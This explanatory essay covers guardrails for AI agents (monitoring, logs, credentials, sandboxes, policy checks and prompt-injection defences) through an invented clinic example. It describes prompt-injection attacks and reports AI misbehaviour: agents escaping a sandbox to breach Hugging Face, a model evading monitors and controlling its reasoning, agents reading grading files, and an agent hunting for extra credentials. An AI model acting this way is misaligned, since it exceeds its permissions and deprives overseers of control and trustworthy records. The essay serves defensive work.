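# Technical guardrails for AI agents: visibility, control and privacy

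## What are guardrails for AI agents, and whom do they serve?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any outside function the model can request, such as a web search, a calendar lookup or a bank transfer. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent can also send the email, read the reply and act on it.

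A guardrail is a technical measure, inside or outside the model, that records, restricts or interrupts what an agent does. This definition covers both automatic checks and approval by a person. Developers sometimes use the word more narrowly. For example, OpenAI's programming guide *Guardrails and human review* uses it only for automatic checks and treats human approval as separate.

AI agents need guardrails because users delegate decisions to them. People who hire a bookkeeper leave some decisions to the bookkeeper and know less than the bookkeeper about what was done. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies it to AI with the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves out most of what matters: which platforms are off limits, when the agent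 should ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who is liable for any harm. Employers handle such gaps with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt warns that these might not work on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate faster and at a larger scale than human agents.

A more modest case, invented but made up of ordinary tasks, shows the same gaps. A medical clinic has an office agent that reads its email, calendars and patient records. The agent also books appointments, sends messages to patients and pays suppliers' invoices. The receptionist tells it that Dr Marsh is away on Thursday, and asks it to move her six patients to next week and let them know.

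### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, tools and instructions, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents*. The software around the model ties these together in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, documents nearly the same cycle for its own agent toolkit. At the clinic it would run like this:

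1. The software combines the receptionist's request with the clinic's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the whole text to the model.
2. The model responds with a request for a tool call: look up Dr Marsh's appointments for Thursday.
3. The software runs the lookup. The model only produces text, and the program around it does the acting.
4. The software adds the result to the text so far and sends everything to the model again.
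5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for each patient's contact details, each free slot and each outgoing message, until the model produces a reply with no tool call in it. That reply, "All six patients have new appointments", goes to the receptionist, and the loop ends.

A guardrail can go at every hand-over in this cycle. One check can read the receptionist's request before the model receives it. Another can inspect a tool call before the software runs it, which is the clinic's last chance to stop a message from being sent. A third can examine a tool's result before it reaches the model. Anthropic's toolkit lets the clinic's own code replace the result at that point, so the code could remove a diagnosis from a patient record before the model processed it. A further check can read the closing reply. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research system that screens agents' activity, also intercepts the registration of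 a tool, before any agent calls it.

What a check can catch depends on where it runs. OpenAI warns that in its toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, output checks only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool checks only on the tools to which a developer has attached them. An output check at the clinic would therefore cover "All six patients have new appointments" but miss the six messages, which were sent as tool calls. The term "output guardrail" is also used inconsistently. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts tool calls among the outputs that an output guardrail inspects, so two products could both advertise an output guardrail and cover quite different things.

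A blocked call does not necessarily end the run, either. In Anthropic's toolkit, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result. Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, so a clinic that blocks one route to a piece of data has to consider the other routes too.

### Who is involved, and what each can see

The provider is the company that runs the model or agent as a service. The operator is the organisation that configures and deploys the agent, here the clinic. The user is the person who gives the agent its task, here the receptionist. Third parties have no say in the agent's instructions, but the agent affects them or holds data about them. They include patients, suppliers and anyone who writes to the clinic's inbox. An overseer is anyone charged with watching or correcting the agent, such as the practice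 manager, the provider's abuse team, an outside auditor or a data protection regulator.

These names are not standard. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the provider the "deployer". The EU's AI Act gives that name to the clinic, since the European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. In the Act, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, while "provider" includes any firm that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name. That would include a company that sells a ready-made clinic assistant built on somebody else's model, so there may be two providers between the receptionist and the model.

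What each party sees without any special arrangement differs a great deal.

| Party | At the clinic | Sees by default | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company running the model | All text going into and out of the model | Whether the message reached the right person |
| Operator | The clinic | Its own instructions and systems, and any record its software keeps | The run as it happens, unless someone is watching |
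| User | The receptionist | The request and the closing reply | The operator's instructions, and often the steps in between |
| Tool provider | The calendar or messaging company | Requests to its own service | The task behind those requests |
| Third party | The patient | The message | Whether an agent wrote it, and on whose account |
| Outside overseer | The auditor or regulator | Very little, until someone hands over records | Most of the run |

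The provider sees the most. Chan and colleagues observe that running an agent lets a company see the agent's inputs and outputs, though the company may choose not to collect them. In Codex, according to Bolin, each model call re-sends the conversation so far, including tool results. If the receptionist's job takes ten model calls and one patient's record comes back after the second, that record goes to the provider eight times, unless the software condenses the history along the way. The provider may still not store a copy. Bolin explains that Codex re-sends everything partly to support customers with zero data retention, a contractual promise not to store inputs and outputs after processing. If a clinic ran a downloadable model on its own machines, the clinic would be able to see what the provider otherwise would.

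Operators can see a lot, but *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it intends its models to behave, notes that they often aren't monitoring conversations in real time. It also tells the model to assume that users may be unable to see the operator's instructions. Third parties see the least. Chan's shorter post, *Visibility into AI Agents*, points out that they might not even know they are dealing with an agent. If something goes wrong, they can observe the harm, but *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) argues that they cannot identify the provider's customer account it came from.

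### Visibility, control, privacy and security

All four of these goals protect someone. They differ in whom they protect, and against whom.

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom an agent is used. Here it also includes information about what the agent does. This information usually comes from live monitoring and stored logs. Visibility protects the people responsible for an agent, and the people affected by its results, against unnoticed mistakes and against users or companies who would prefer that mistakes go unnoticed. For example, it lets the practice manager find out that the agent has paid an invoice twice.

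Control is the ability to limit, approve, interrupt, stop or reverse an agent's actions, for instance through permissions or a person's approval. It protects much the same people, but against what the agent will do next. Chan says plainly that information alone does not reduce risk, because somebody has to be able to act on it quickly. For example, if nobody at the clinic could stop a payment, a complete record of it would be useful mainly for accounting.

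Privacy protects the people described in the data from anyone, including overseers, who would learn more about them than the purpose requires. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents take over a wide range of human activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, which governments or providers could abuse for surveillance. At the clinic, the exposure falls mostly on patients, who did not choose the agent.

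Security protects the clinic's systems, money and data against outsiders who break in and insiders who exceed their access. It overlaps with privacy but does not cover all of it. A thief who copies the clinic's logs violates both. An employee of the provider who reads a patient's message under a valid contract does not breach security, but the patient may still object on privacy grounds.

The loop itself makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for the agent to read, worded so that the model will take it as an instruction. For example, an emailed invoice might contain a line telling the agent to forward the patient list to an outside address. The software puts the email into the same running text as the receptionist's request, so the model has to work out which instructions to follow. *Claude's Constitution* directs the model to treat instructions inside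 such material as information, not as commands, and gives a shared email as an example. Anthropic aims to train the model to do this but concedes that the model's behaviour might not always match the document. Developers therefore add checks outside the model. OpenAI offers one that runs before and after each tool call to test whether the agent's actions fit what the user wanted. *MAS-Guard* uses one check to search tool results for planted instructions and another to assess whether the user's intent supports an action that would change something.

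Checks of this kind can miss an attack, which is the argument for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent that moves appointments needs a calendar and some phone numbers, but not diagnoses or the clinic's bank account. If it cannot open the patient list, no planted sentence can make it forward the list. The same restriction keeps the list from the provider, so it helps with control, security and privacy. It is less convenient for the clinic, because someone has to work out what each task needs.

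### One message, several records

The goals conflict even over a single message. One of the six, "Your heart clinic follow-up with Dr Marsh has moved to Monday at 10:15," reveals that the recipient is a heart patient.

The clinic wants to be able to show that the message went to the right person, at whose request and under which rule. An ordinary tool history may not be enough. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), it can show that a message went out without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy permitted the action, whether the message included private data, or who can retract it. The patient wants to know that software wrote to her and who is responsible for it, and she wants as few copies of the word "heart" as possible. The provider wants signs of abuse and enough technical detail to find faults. It has little use for the patient's name, and keeping the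 name creates a risk.

A regulator investigating a complaint wants the most information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct the circumstances of an agent's action, including the people, data, model versions and approvals involved. The US standards body NIST has a similar design principle, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), that security-relevant actions should be traceable "to the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". But a data protection regulator may also ask the clinic why it kept so much information.

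Suppose two patients share a surname and the clinic's agent sends the message to the wrong one. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a study of an agent that can send messages and modify files, argues that a good record should show what context the agent used, which step introduced the problem and how the outcome happened. Here, the faulty step was a search that returned two people. A full record of that search contains both patients' details, so everyone who investigates the disclosure will see them too.

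*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* calls this tension a paradox and argues that engineering alone cannot resolve it, because someone has to weigh accountability against data minimisation (collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose requires), storage limits and confidentiality. That is probably true of part of the problem. The central question is which of these goals conflict in any design and which conflict only in common ones.

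How long to keep logs looks like a true conflict between privacy and investigation. Chan and colleagues note that some harms surface long after an agent has finished, so logs may have to be kept for much longer than the agent runs. A patient who wants every trace deleted within a month cannot also have a full investigation two years later. Other conflicts seem to come from how systems are usually built. A receptionist can move an appointment without the provider receiving a diagnosis, and a log can point to the clinic's own copy of a message instead of holding another. *When Agents Act Unwatched* rejects retaining everything and calls for role-based access, retention rules and a way to extract the minimum evidence that a dispute needs. The case of the two patients with the same surname falls in between. An investigator has to learn that the search returned two matches and that the agent used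 the wrong one, but whether the investigator also has to learn the patients' names depends on the record's design.

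## How can an agent's actions be made visible?

Overseers can check an agent's activity while it works or read a record of it afterwards. Chan and colleagues treat real-time monitoring and activity logs as separate measures because a company can adopt either without the other. They give the example of a messaging app whose filter deletes harmful messages instantly without needing to store the chats.

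### Real-time monitoring

Software usually monitors agents, since they act too quickly and too often for a person to follow. When the software flags an action, the provider or operator can block it, pause the agent or alert someone. Chan and colleagues suggest holding some significant actions until the user confirms them, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. At the clinic, a large payment to a new supplier could wait until the practice manager confirms it.

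A live monitor has to decide at once, so it can catch only problems it can recognise at that moment. According to Chan and colleagues, it may be best suited to enforcing clear rules, such as limits on tools, usage caps and bans on leaking sensitive information. A rule could stop the clinic's agent from texting a test result, but would be less likely to stop a properly worded message to the wrong patient. Some problems also appear only when many agents act together. For example, thousands of agents moving data quickly could bring down a server, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

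Even the largest developers adopted live monitoring only recently. In March 2026, Tarre reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor reviewed its coding agents' sessions after they ended. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

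OpenAI then expanded its system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an unplanned test in September. A model in training exploited a faulty setting in the internet's address system to get online. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the July incident with the new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. Diario TI points out that no independent validation of the replay has appeared. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the monitors after studying that incident.

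Fifteen minutes is quick for a security team, and monitoring at that speed can limit an incident that unfolds over hours. But the clinic's agent could send all six of its messages in less than a minute, so stopping a single message requires a check that runs before the tool call.

Most operators have far less monitoring than OpenAI. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that no mature infrastructure exists for monitoring agents in the numbers and complexity that companies are deploying. They mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

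### Activity logs at four levels of detail

Logs let people review mistakes that a live monitor misses. Chan and colleagues add that logs can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour, which developers can then set their monitors to flag. The main design choice is how much to record.

Suppose the two patients who share a surname in the earlier case are Maria and Martha Lindqvist. The agent moves Maria's appointment, searches for "Lindqvist" to find a phone number, gets two results and texts Martha. The clinic could record this in four ways.

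| Level | What the record contains | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "Moved six appointments for Dr Marsh and sent six messages." | Did the agent report finishing the job? |
| Tool calls only | A patient search, a booking for patient 2088 and a message to patient 4471, each with a time | What did the agent do, in what order, and whom did it contact? |
| Full inputs and outputs | The receptionist's request, both search results and the text of the message | What information did the agent have, and what did it disclose? |
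| Full trace with chain of thought | All of this in linked order, plus the model's text: "Two matches. The first has visited recently, so I'll use that number." | What reason did the model give for its choice? |

The summary doesn't reveal the mistake, because six messages did go out. Anyone who compares the two patient numbers in the list of tool calls can see the mistake, but not its cause. The full inputs and outputs show that the search was ambiguous. That is probably all the clinic needs to know to fix the fault, since it can require a date of birth whenever a search returns two people. The chain of thought adds the model's stated reason, which might help a developer if it was the real one. Each fuller record also copies more information about both women.

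The clinic's log has gaps at every level because other companies do part of the work. The messaging company, for example, can see whether the text arrived. Chan and colleagues expect the deployer's logs to be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent, and the tool provider's logs for understanding how the tool affects the world. They also want logs to cover changes to an agent's memory and any further agents it starts. Without these records, an investigator could be unable to trace what happened when one agent continues another's work.

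### Traces, formats and storage

A trace is an ordered record of one task that links its model calls, tool calls and results. The links matter when an agent does several things at once. If the clinic's agent is handling forty requests, a plain list of calls may not show which search led to which message.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard that engineers already use to follow requests through ordinary software. It builds a trace out of "spans", each of which covers one operation and records its start time, end time, identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it. The spans for the message to Martha and the search would both include the identifier of the receptionist's task. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add common names for details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. Recording full prompts and outputs is optional. If the messaging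 company also stored the task's identifier, an investigator could link its log to the clinic's.

Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared industry format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with rules on access and retention built in from the start. This would let a clinic use one monitoring product for agents from several companies. The format would not make the records complete, because it only labels what the software records.

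They also argue that keeping and processing every step would become impractical for a bank, but give no figures. Some of the burden comes from careless design. As Bolin's account of Codex described, each model call re-sends the conversation so far. If ten calls each add 8 kilobytes, a log that stores every request whole needs 8 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 440 kilobytes, while a log that stores only the additions needs 80. Even the larger log comes to about 160 gigabytes a year at 1,000 tasks a day, which would fit on a laptop. For text, then, a clinic would probably spend much less on storage than on protecting the records and paying for a person or a model to read them.

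### What an agent's own record leaves out

An agent's trace normally records each tool call as a single event. If the call starts a program, the trace includes the command and what the program printed, but not the files it opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent runs a script to refresh some data. The script uploads the user's private security keys to an outside server and then does the expected work. The agent's trace shows one command that finished successfully.

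The agent need not be hiding anything for this to happen, as the software around it never had the information. The operating system does have it, because a program must ask the operating system whenever it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a network. Engineers call these requests system calls, and AgentSpy records them:

1. AgentSpy starts the agent in a fresh virtual machine, with a configuration file that fixes its tools, permissions and network access.
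2. Monitoring tools inside the machine, but outside the agent, log system calls by the agent and by every program it starts. They also record network traffic when the aim is to study how the agent works.
3. One analysis reduces each run to the commands, files and outside computers involved, with a count for each, so that developers can compare repeated runs of a task.
4. Another analysis applies fixed security rules. It raises an alert if a program reads a private key, changes files outside the agent's workspace, gains extra privileges or contacts a server that is not on an approved list.

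Bühler and colleagues ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each. They looked only at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's tests. A clinic that judged its agent by results alone would have seen no problem with any of these. But in 16 of them (18%), at least one run did something unrelated to the task, most often contacting an online service that nobody had asked for. In six (7%), the agent read the files used for grading. In 15 (17%), it reached the result without using some or all of the guidance that developers had supplied.

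For the security test, the researchers planted malicious scripts in the instruction packages for five tasks. The agent carried out the planted behaviour in 18 of 25 runs. AgentSpy caught 14 of those and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without harmful behaviour. In all four missed runs, the script added an attacker's address to a software project's settings for later use. It broke no rule because it stayed inside the permitted folder and made no network connections. The test covered only five scenarios and one model, so the 78% detection rate is a rough guide at best. Bühler and colleagues also found no significant slowdown, though they acknowledge that ten runs per condition could reveal only a large one.

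System-level records have the opposite weakness to an agent's trace. They show in detail what happened on the machine but little about what it meant. They would show the clinic's agent connecting to the messaging company, but the connection is normally encrypted, so they wouldn't show that Martha received Maria's message. They also cover only that machine, whereas many of an agent's tools run on other companies' servers. Investigators therefore want both kinds of record. OpenAI's monitoring system combines them for its most sensitive work. According to Diario TI, it checks an agent's transcript against network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

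### Chain of thought as evidence

Neither kind of record explains why an agent did something, but the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, sometimes does. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assigned task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that the model often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning before it exceeded them. Without that text, an investigator might have attributed the attacks to a misunderstanding.

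In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. It works only if the reasoning behind an action appears in the text and the monitor draws the right conclusion from it. Results from 2026 cast doubt on both conditions.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a test question. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These figures may overstate the problem. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, and that for some models, over half of the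 explanations judged unfaithful counted as faithful under other measures.

More worryingly, a model could adjust its reasoning to suit whoever is reading it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* offered reassuring evidence, but that changed in September with Astra. When OpenAI asked models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases on medium-length chains, according to Financial Express. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls, with no reasoning text.

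OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that models of its class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. These findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But a chain of thought that shows no wrongdoing is now weak evidence that nothing went wrong when it comes from such a model.

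OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture let models do more reasoning without writing it down, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI says both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it produces any words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

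An agent's full chain of thought can also mislead the monitor that reads it. AISI had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, look for violations in GPT-6 Astra's records. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. A plausible excuse in the text may have led the monitor to dismiss a real violation, or two models from the same family may share blind spots, a risk that AISI raises. In other experiments, reading the chain of thought helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

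Because these results are mixed, a cautious operator could run one check on the actions alone and let the chain of thought add alerts but never cancel them, though this would cause more false alarms. Better training may eventually help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing reasoning that was informative about their own output, and report that monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded. The method is new and these results come from its developers, so it remains unclear whether it would work on a model like Astra.

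Many operators never get the full text of an agent's reasoning. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return it encrypted, so the operator can see only the agent's actions. A summary is easier to use, but it could easily omit the line about two matching patients, and the operator couldn't check because only the provider has the original. OpenAI temporarily asked even AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. The clinic can still keep full inputs and outputs, which would be enough to find the fault in the Lindqvist case.

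### Why most alerts are false

However good the records are, someone has to find the few that matter. Suppose that a monitor checks 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and fairly optimistic.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 10 | 999,990 | |
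| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept by a second check | 8.55 on average | about 20 | about 30% |

The monitor raises about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are genuine. The rest are false alarms, because even a tiny error rate produces many of them when applied to a vast number of harmless actions. At ten minutes an alert, a reviewer would need 168 hours to check them all, and would probably stop paying attention well before the end. Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss the important ones.

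A second check that keeps 95% of the genuine alerts and 2% of the false ones reduces the total to about 29, or under five hours' work. It also lowers the chance of catching each harmful action from 90% to 85.5%. These results assume that the second check achieves its 95% and 2% rates on the alerts that the first check passes on, which are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the same excuses mislead both checks, the real figures will be worse.

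Sampling reduces the work using fewer resources and can show how busy an agent is, but it would be a poor way to find a misdirected message. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the practice of logging one network packet in every thousand. At that rate, a sample of these actions would have roughly a 1% chance of including any of the ten harmful ones.

### Tiered checking and its cost

Tiered checking runs a lightweight test on everything and reserves resource-intensive tests for whatever the lightweight one flags. The lightweight test can raise many false alarms and still be useful, because a flag leads only to a closer look.

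The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, whose classifiers block attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran separate classifiers over all inputs and outputs, which increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first screened exchanges with a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers a model computes internally while it produces text. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it took about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and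 the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges for refusal.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that the overhead fell from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic's own publications support this, but the two figures are for different models. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 1% figure for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the earlier figure of 23.7% was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus models are larger and more expensive, so part of the fall may come from measuring the overhead against a larger base. Cunningham and colleagues compare the two generations of classifier directly and put the new system's overhead at 3.5% of the old one's. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, the claim of a very large saving looks sound.

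The saving may not carry over to agents, because a request for weapons information is fairly well defined, while a harmful action by an agent could be almost anything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for this broader problem. Probes run first, then a model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigating agent then reconstructs suspicious cases and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, and skips the probes entirely for its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs. The random sample would rarely catch a particular missed action, but it can show OpenAI what kinds of action the probes miss. OpenAI says that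 monitoring all of Astra's tool use for outside customers carries a "significant compute cost", but does not give a figure.

The clinic cannot copy the part of either system that needs the least computation, since a model's internal numbers stay with the provider, but it can still build its own tiers of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes work more heavily than tasks such as summarising meeting notes, so the clinic would start with messages and payments. An ordinary line of code could compare the patient number on each outgoing message with the number on the appointment that had just moved, and pass any mismatch to the receptionist. This check would have held back the message to Martha Lindqvist with very little computation.

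## How can an agent be limited, interrupted or stopped?

The clinic needs controls to stop an agent, because logs and monitors can't do it by themselves. These controls take effect at different moments. Credentials and sandboxes are set up before the agent starts work and limit what it can do. Policy checks and human approval happen after the model requests a tool call and before the call runs. While the agent works, a person can watch, pause or stop it, and rollback can repair some of what it has already done. The clinic has to set the early controls without knowing exactly what the agent will try to do, and the later ones may take effect only after harm has occurred.

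### Scoped credentials

A credential is the password, key or token that a program presents to use a service. A scoped credential works only for certain records or actions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes credential scoping in the minimal set of parts an agent needs. For the receptionist's request, the clinic could issue a credential that lets the agent read and move Dr Marsh's appointments for the next two weeks. An attacker's email might still trick the model into trying to cancel another doctor's appointments, but the calendar company's server would reject the request.

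An agent can use an online service while the real credential for that service is kept outside the agent's environment. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, connects this way to GitHub, a site where developers store code. The agent has only a limited credential. A program outside its environment checks that each request concerns the right part of the project, then attaches the real credential and passes the request on to GitHub. An attacker who took control of the agent would therefore not be able to steal the real credential from it.

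Someone has to set a credential's scope in advance, and it is easy to request more access than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions an internal request for read-only access to billing data, for which Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Even a well-scoped credential doesn't prevent mistakes within its scope, so the clinic's agent could still move all six patients to the wrong week.

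### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the limits, so they also apply to any program the agent starts. The key-stealing script in the AgentSpy example would have failed in a sandbox that blocked access to the keys or to the outside server.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and networks. A hijacked agent can send out any secret it can read if the network is unrestricted, and it can break out of the sandbox and gain network access if the files are. The person setting up the sandbox only has to list folders and servers, not understand the task in detail. The agent can then work within those limits without asking permission for every step. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%.

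Sandboxes are less useful for an agent whose job is to contact other people. The clinic's agent has to reach the messaging company, and a sandbox that allows the connection cannot distinguish a correct message from a misdirected one. Anthropic's documentation warns that any approach that allows outgoing connections can still leak data the agent can read. It adds that isolation doesn't change what the agent sends to the model's provider, so a sandbox does not keep patient records from the provider.

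A sandbox can also break, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face incident in July. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. Many showed users that the agent was working in a sandbox, but few showed whether the sandbox was still intact. Feng and colleagues want regulators to prioritize indicators of sandbox integrity, because developers have little commercial reason to add them on their own.

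### A policy check on each tool call

A policy check is code that inspects a tool call before it runs, then allows it, refuses it or passes it to a person. It can use facts about the current task that a sandbox never receives. One rule for the clinic's messages might be:

> The agent may message a patient if it has moved that patient's appointment during this task, the phone number comes from that patient's record, and the text follows the standard template. If the number belongs to another patient, or the text doesn't follow the template, the receptionist decides whether to send the message. The software blocks any message to a number or address outside the patient records.

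Suppose the agent has moved Maria Lindqvist's appointment and asks to text the number in her record: "Your appointment with Dr Marsh has moved to Monday at 10:15." The software confirms that Maria is among the patients whose appointments have moved, that the number matches her record, and that the message matches the template. It then sends the message without asking a person to approve it.

If the agent picks Martha Lindqvist's number instead, the software holds the message, because Martha's appointment hasn't moved, and the receptionist chooses Maria.

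Later, the agent opens an invoice with a planted instruction to email Thursday's patient list to an attacker. If the model follows the instruction, the software blocks the email because the address isn't in the patient records, and alerts the practice manager.

To apply the rule, the software needs the list of moved appointments and the patients' phone numbers, but no diagnoses. The template also leaves out the words "heart clinic follow-up", so the messaging company and anyone who picks up Maria's phone learn less about her. The same rule gives the clinic more control and its patients more privacy. However, it also leaves some work unfinished. If Maria has to fast before her new appointment, the agent can't tell her until the receptionist approves the extra sentence.

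The rule also works only if the clinic's records are correct. An attacker could write to the clinic, pretending to be Maria, and ask it to update her phone number. If the agent makes the change, the software will later approve a message to the attacker because the number matches the record. The clinic would need another rule for changes to contact details.

Nobody can write such rules for everything a coding agent might do, so Anthropic uses a model, called a classifier, to check the agent's actions. In August 2026 it made this "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attack.

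Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A developer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. At the clinic, a similar classifier might treat "sort out Thursday" as permission to cancel appointments.

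### Keeping instructions apart from data

All these checks come after the model has read its input, including any attack. Such attacks can affect even widely used products. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from adding to the agent's plan. It builds on a proposal by the developer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models, only one of which reads untrusted material. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, set out how it works. Suppose that the receptionist asks the clinic's agent to pay the invoice that its glove supplier emailed this morning:

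1. A planning model reads the receptionist's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment.
2. CaMeL's software runs the program. It passes the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the requested values.
3. The software tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. The account number's tag shows that it came from an email.
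4. Before each tool call, the software applies a policy to the values and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

A planted line such as "also forward the patient list" now achieves very little, because the planning model never reads it and the quarantined model cannot forward anything. But the line could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, and the agent would then follow the correct plan but pay the attacker. The policy in step 4 is meant to prevent this. For example, the clinic could require that account numbers for payments come from its own list of suppliers.

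The tags that record who may read a value also protect privacy. If only staff and the patient may read a diagnosis, the software can block an email that would send it to a supplier. It can also block a summary based on the diagnosis, because it tracks which values each new value depends on. These checks work equally well against attacks and innocent mistakes. They do not hide the diagnosis from the model provider if the quarantined model runs on the provider's machines.

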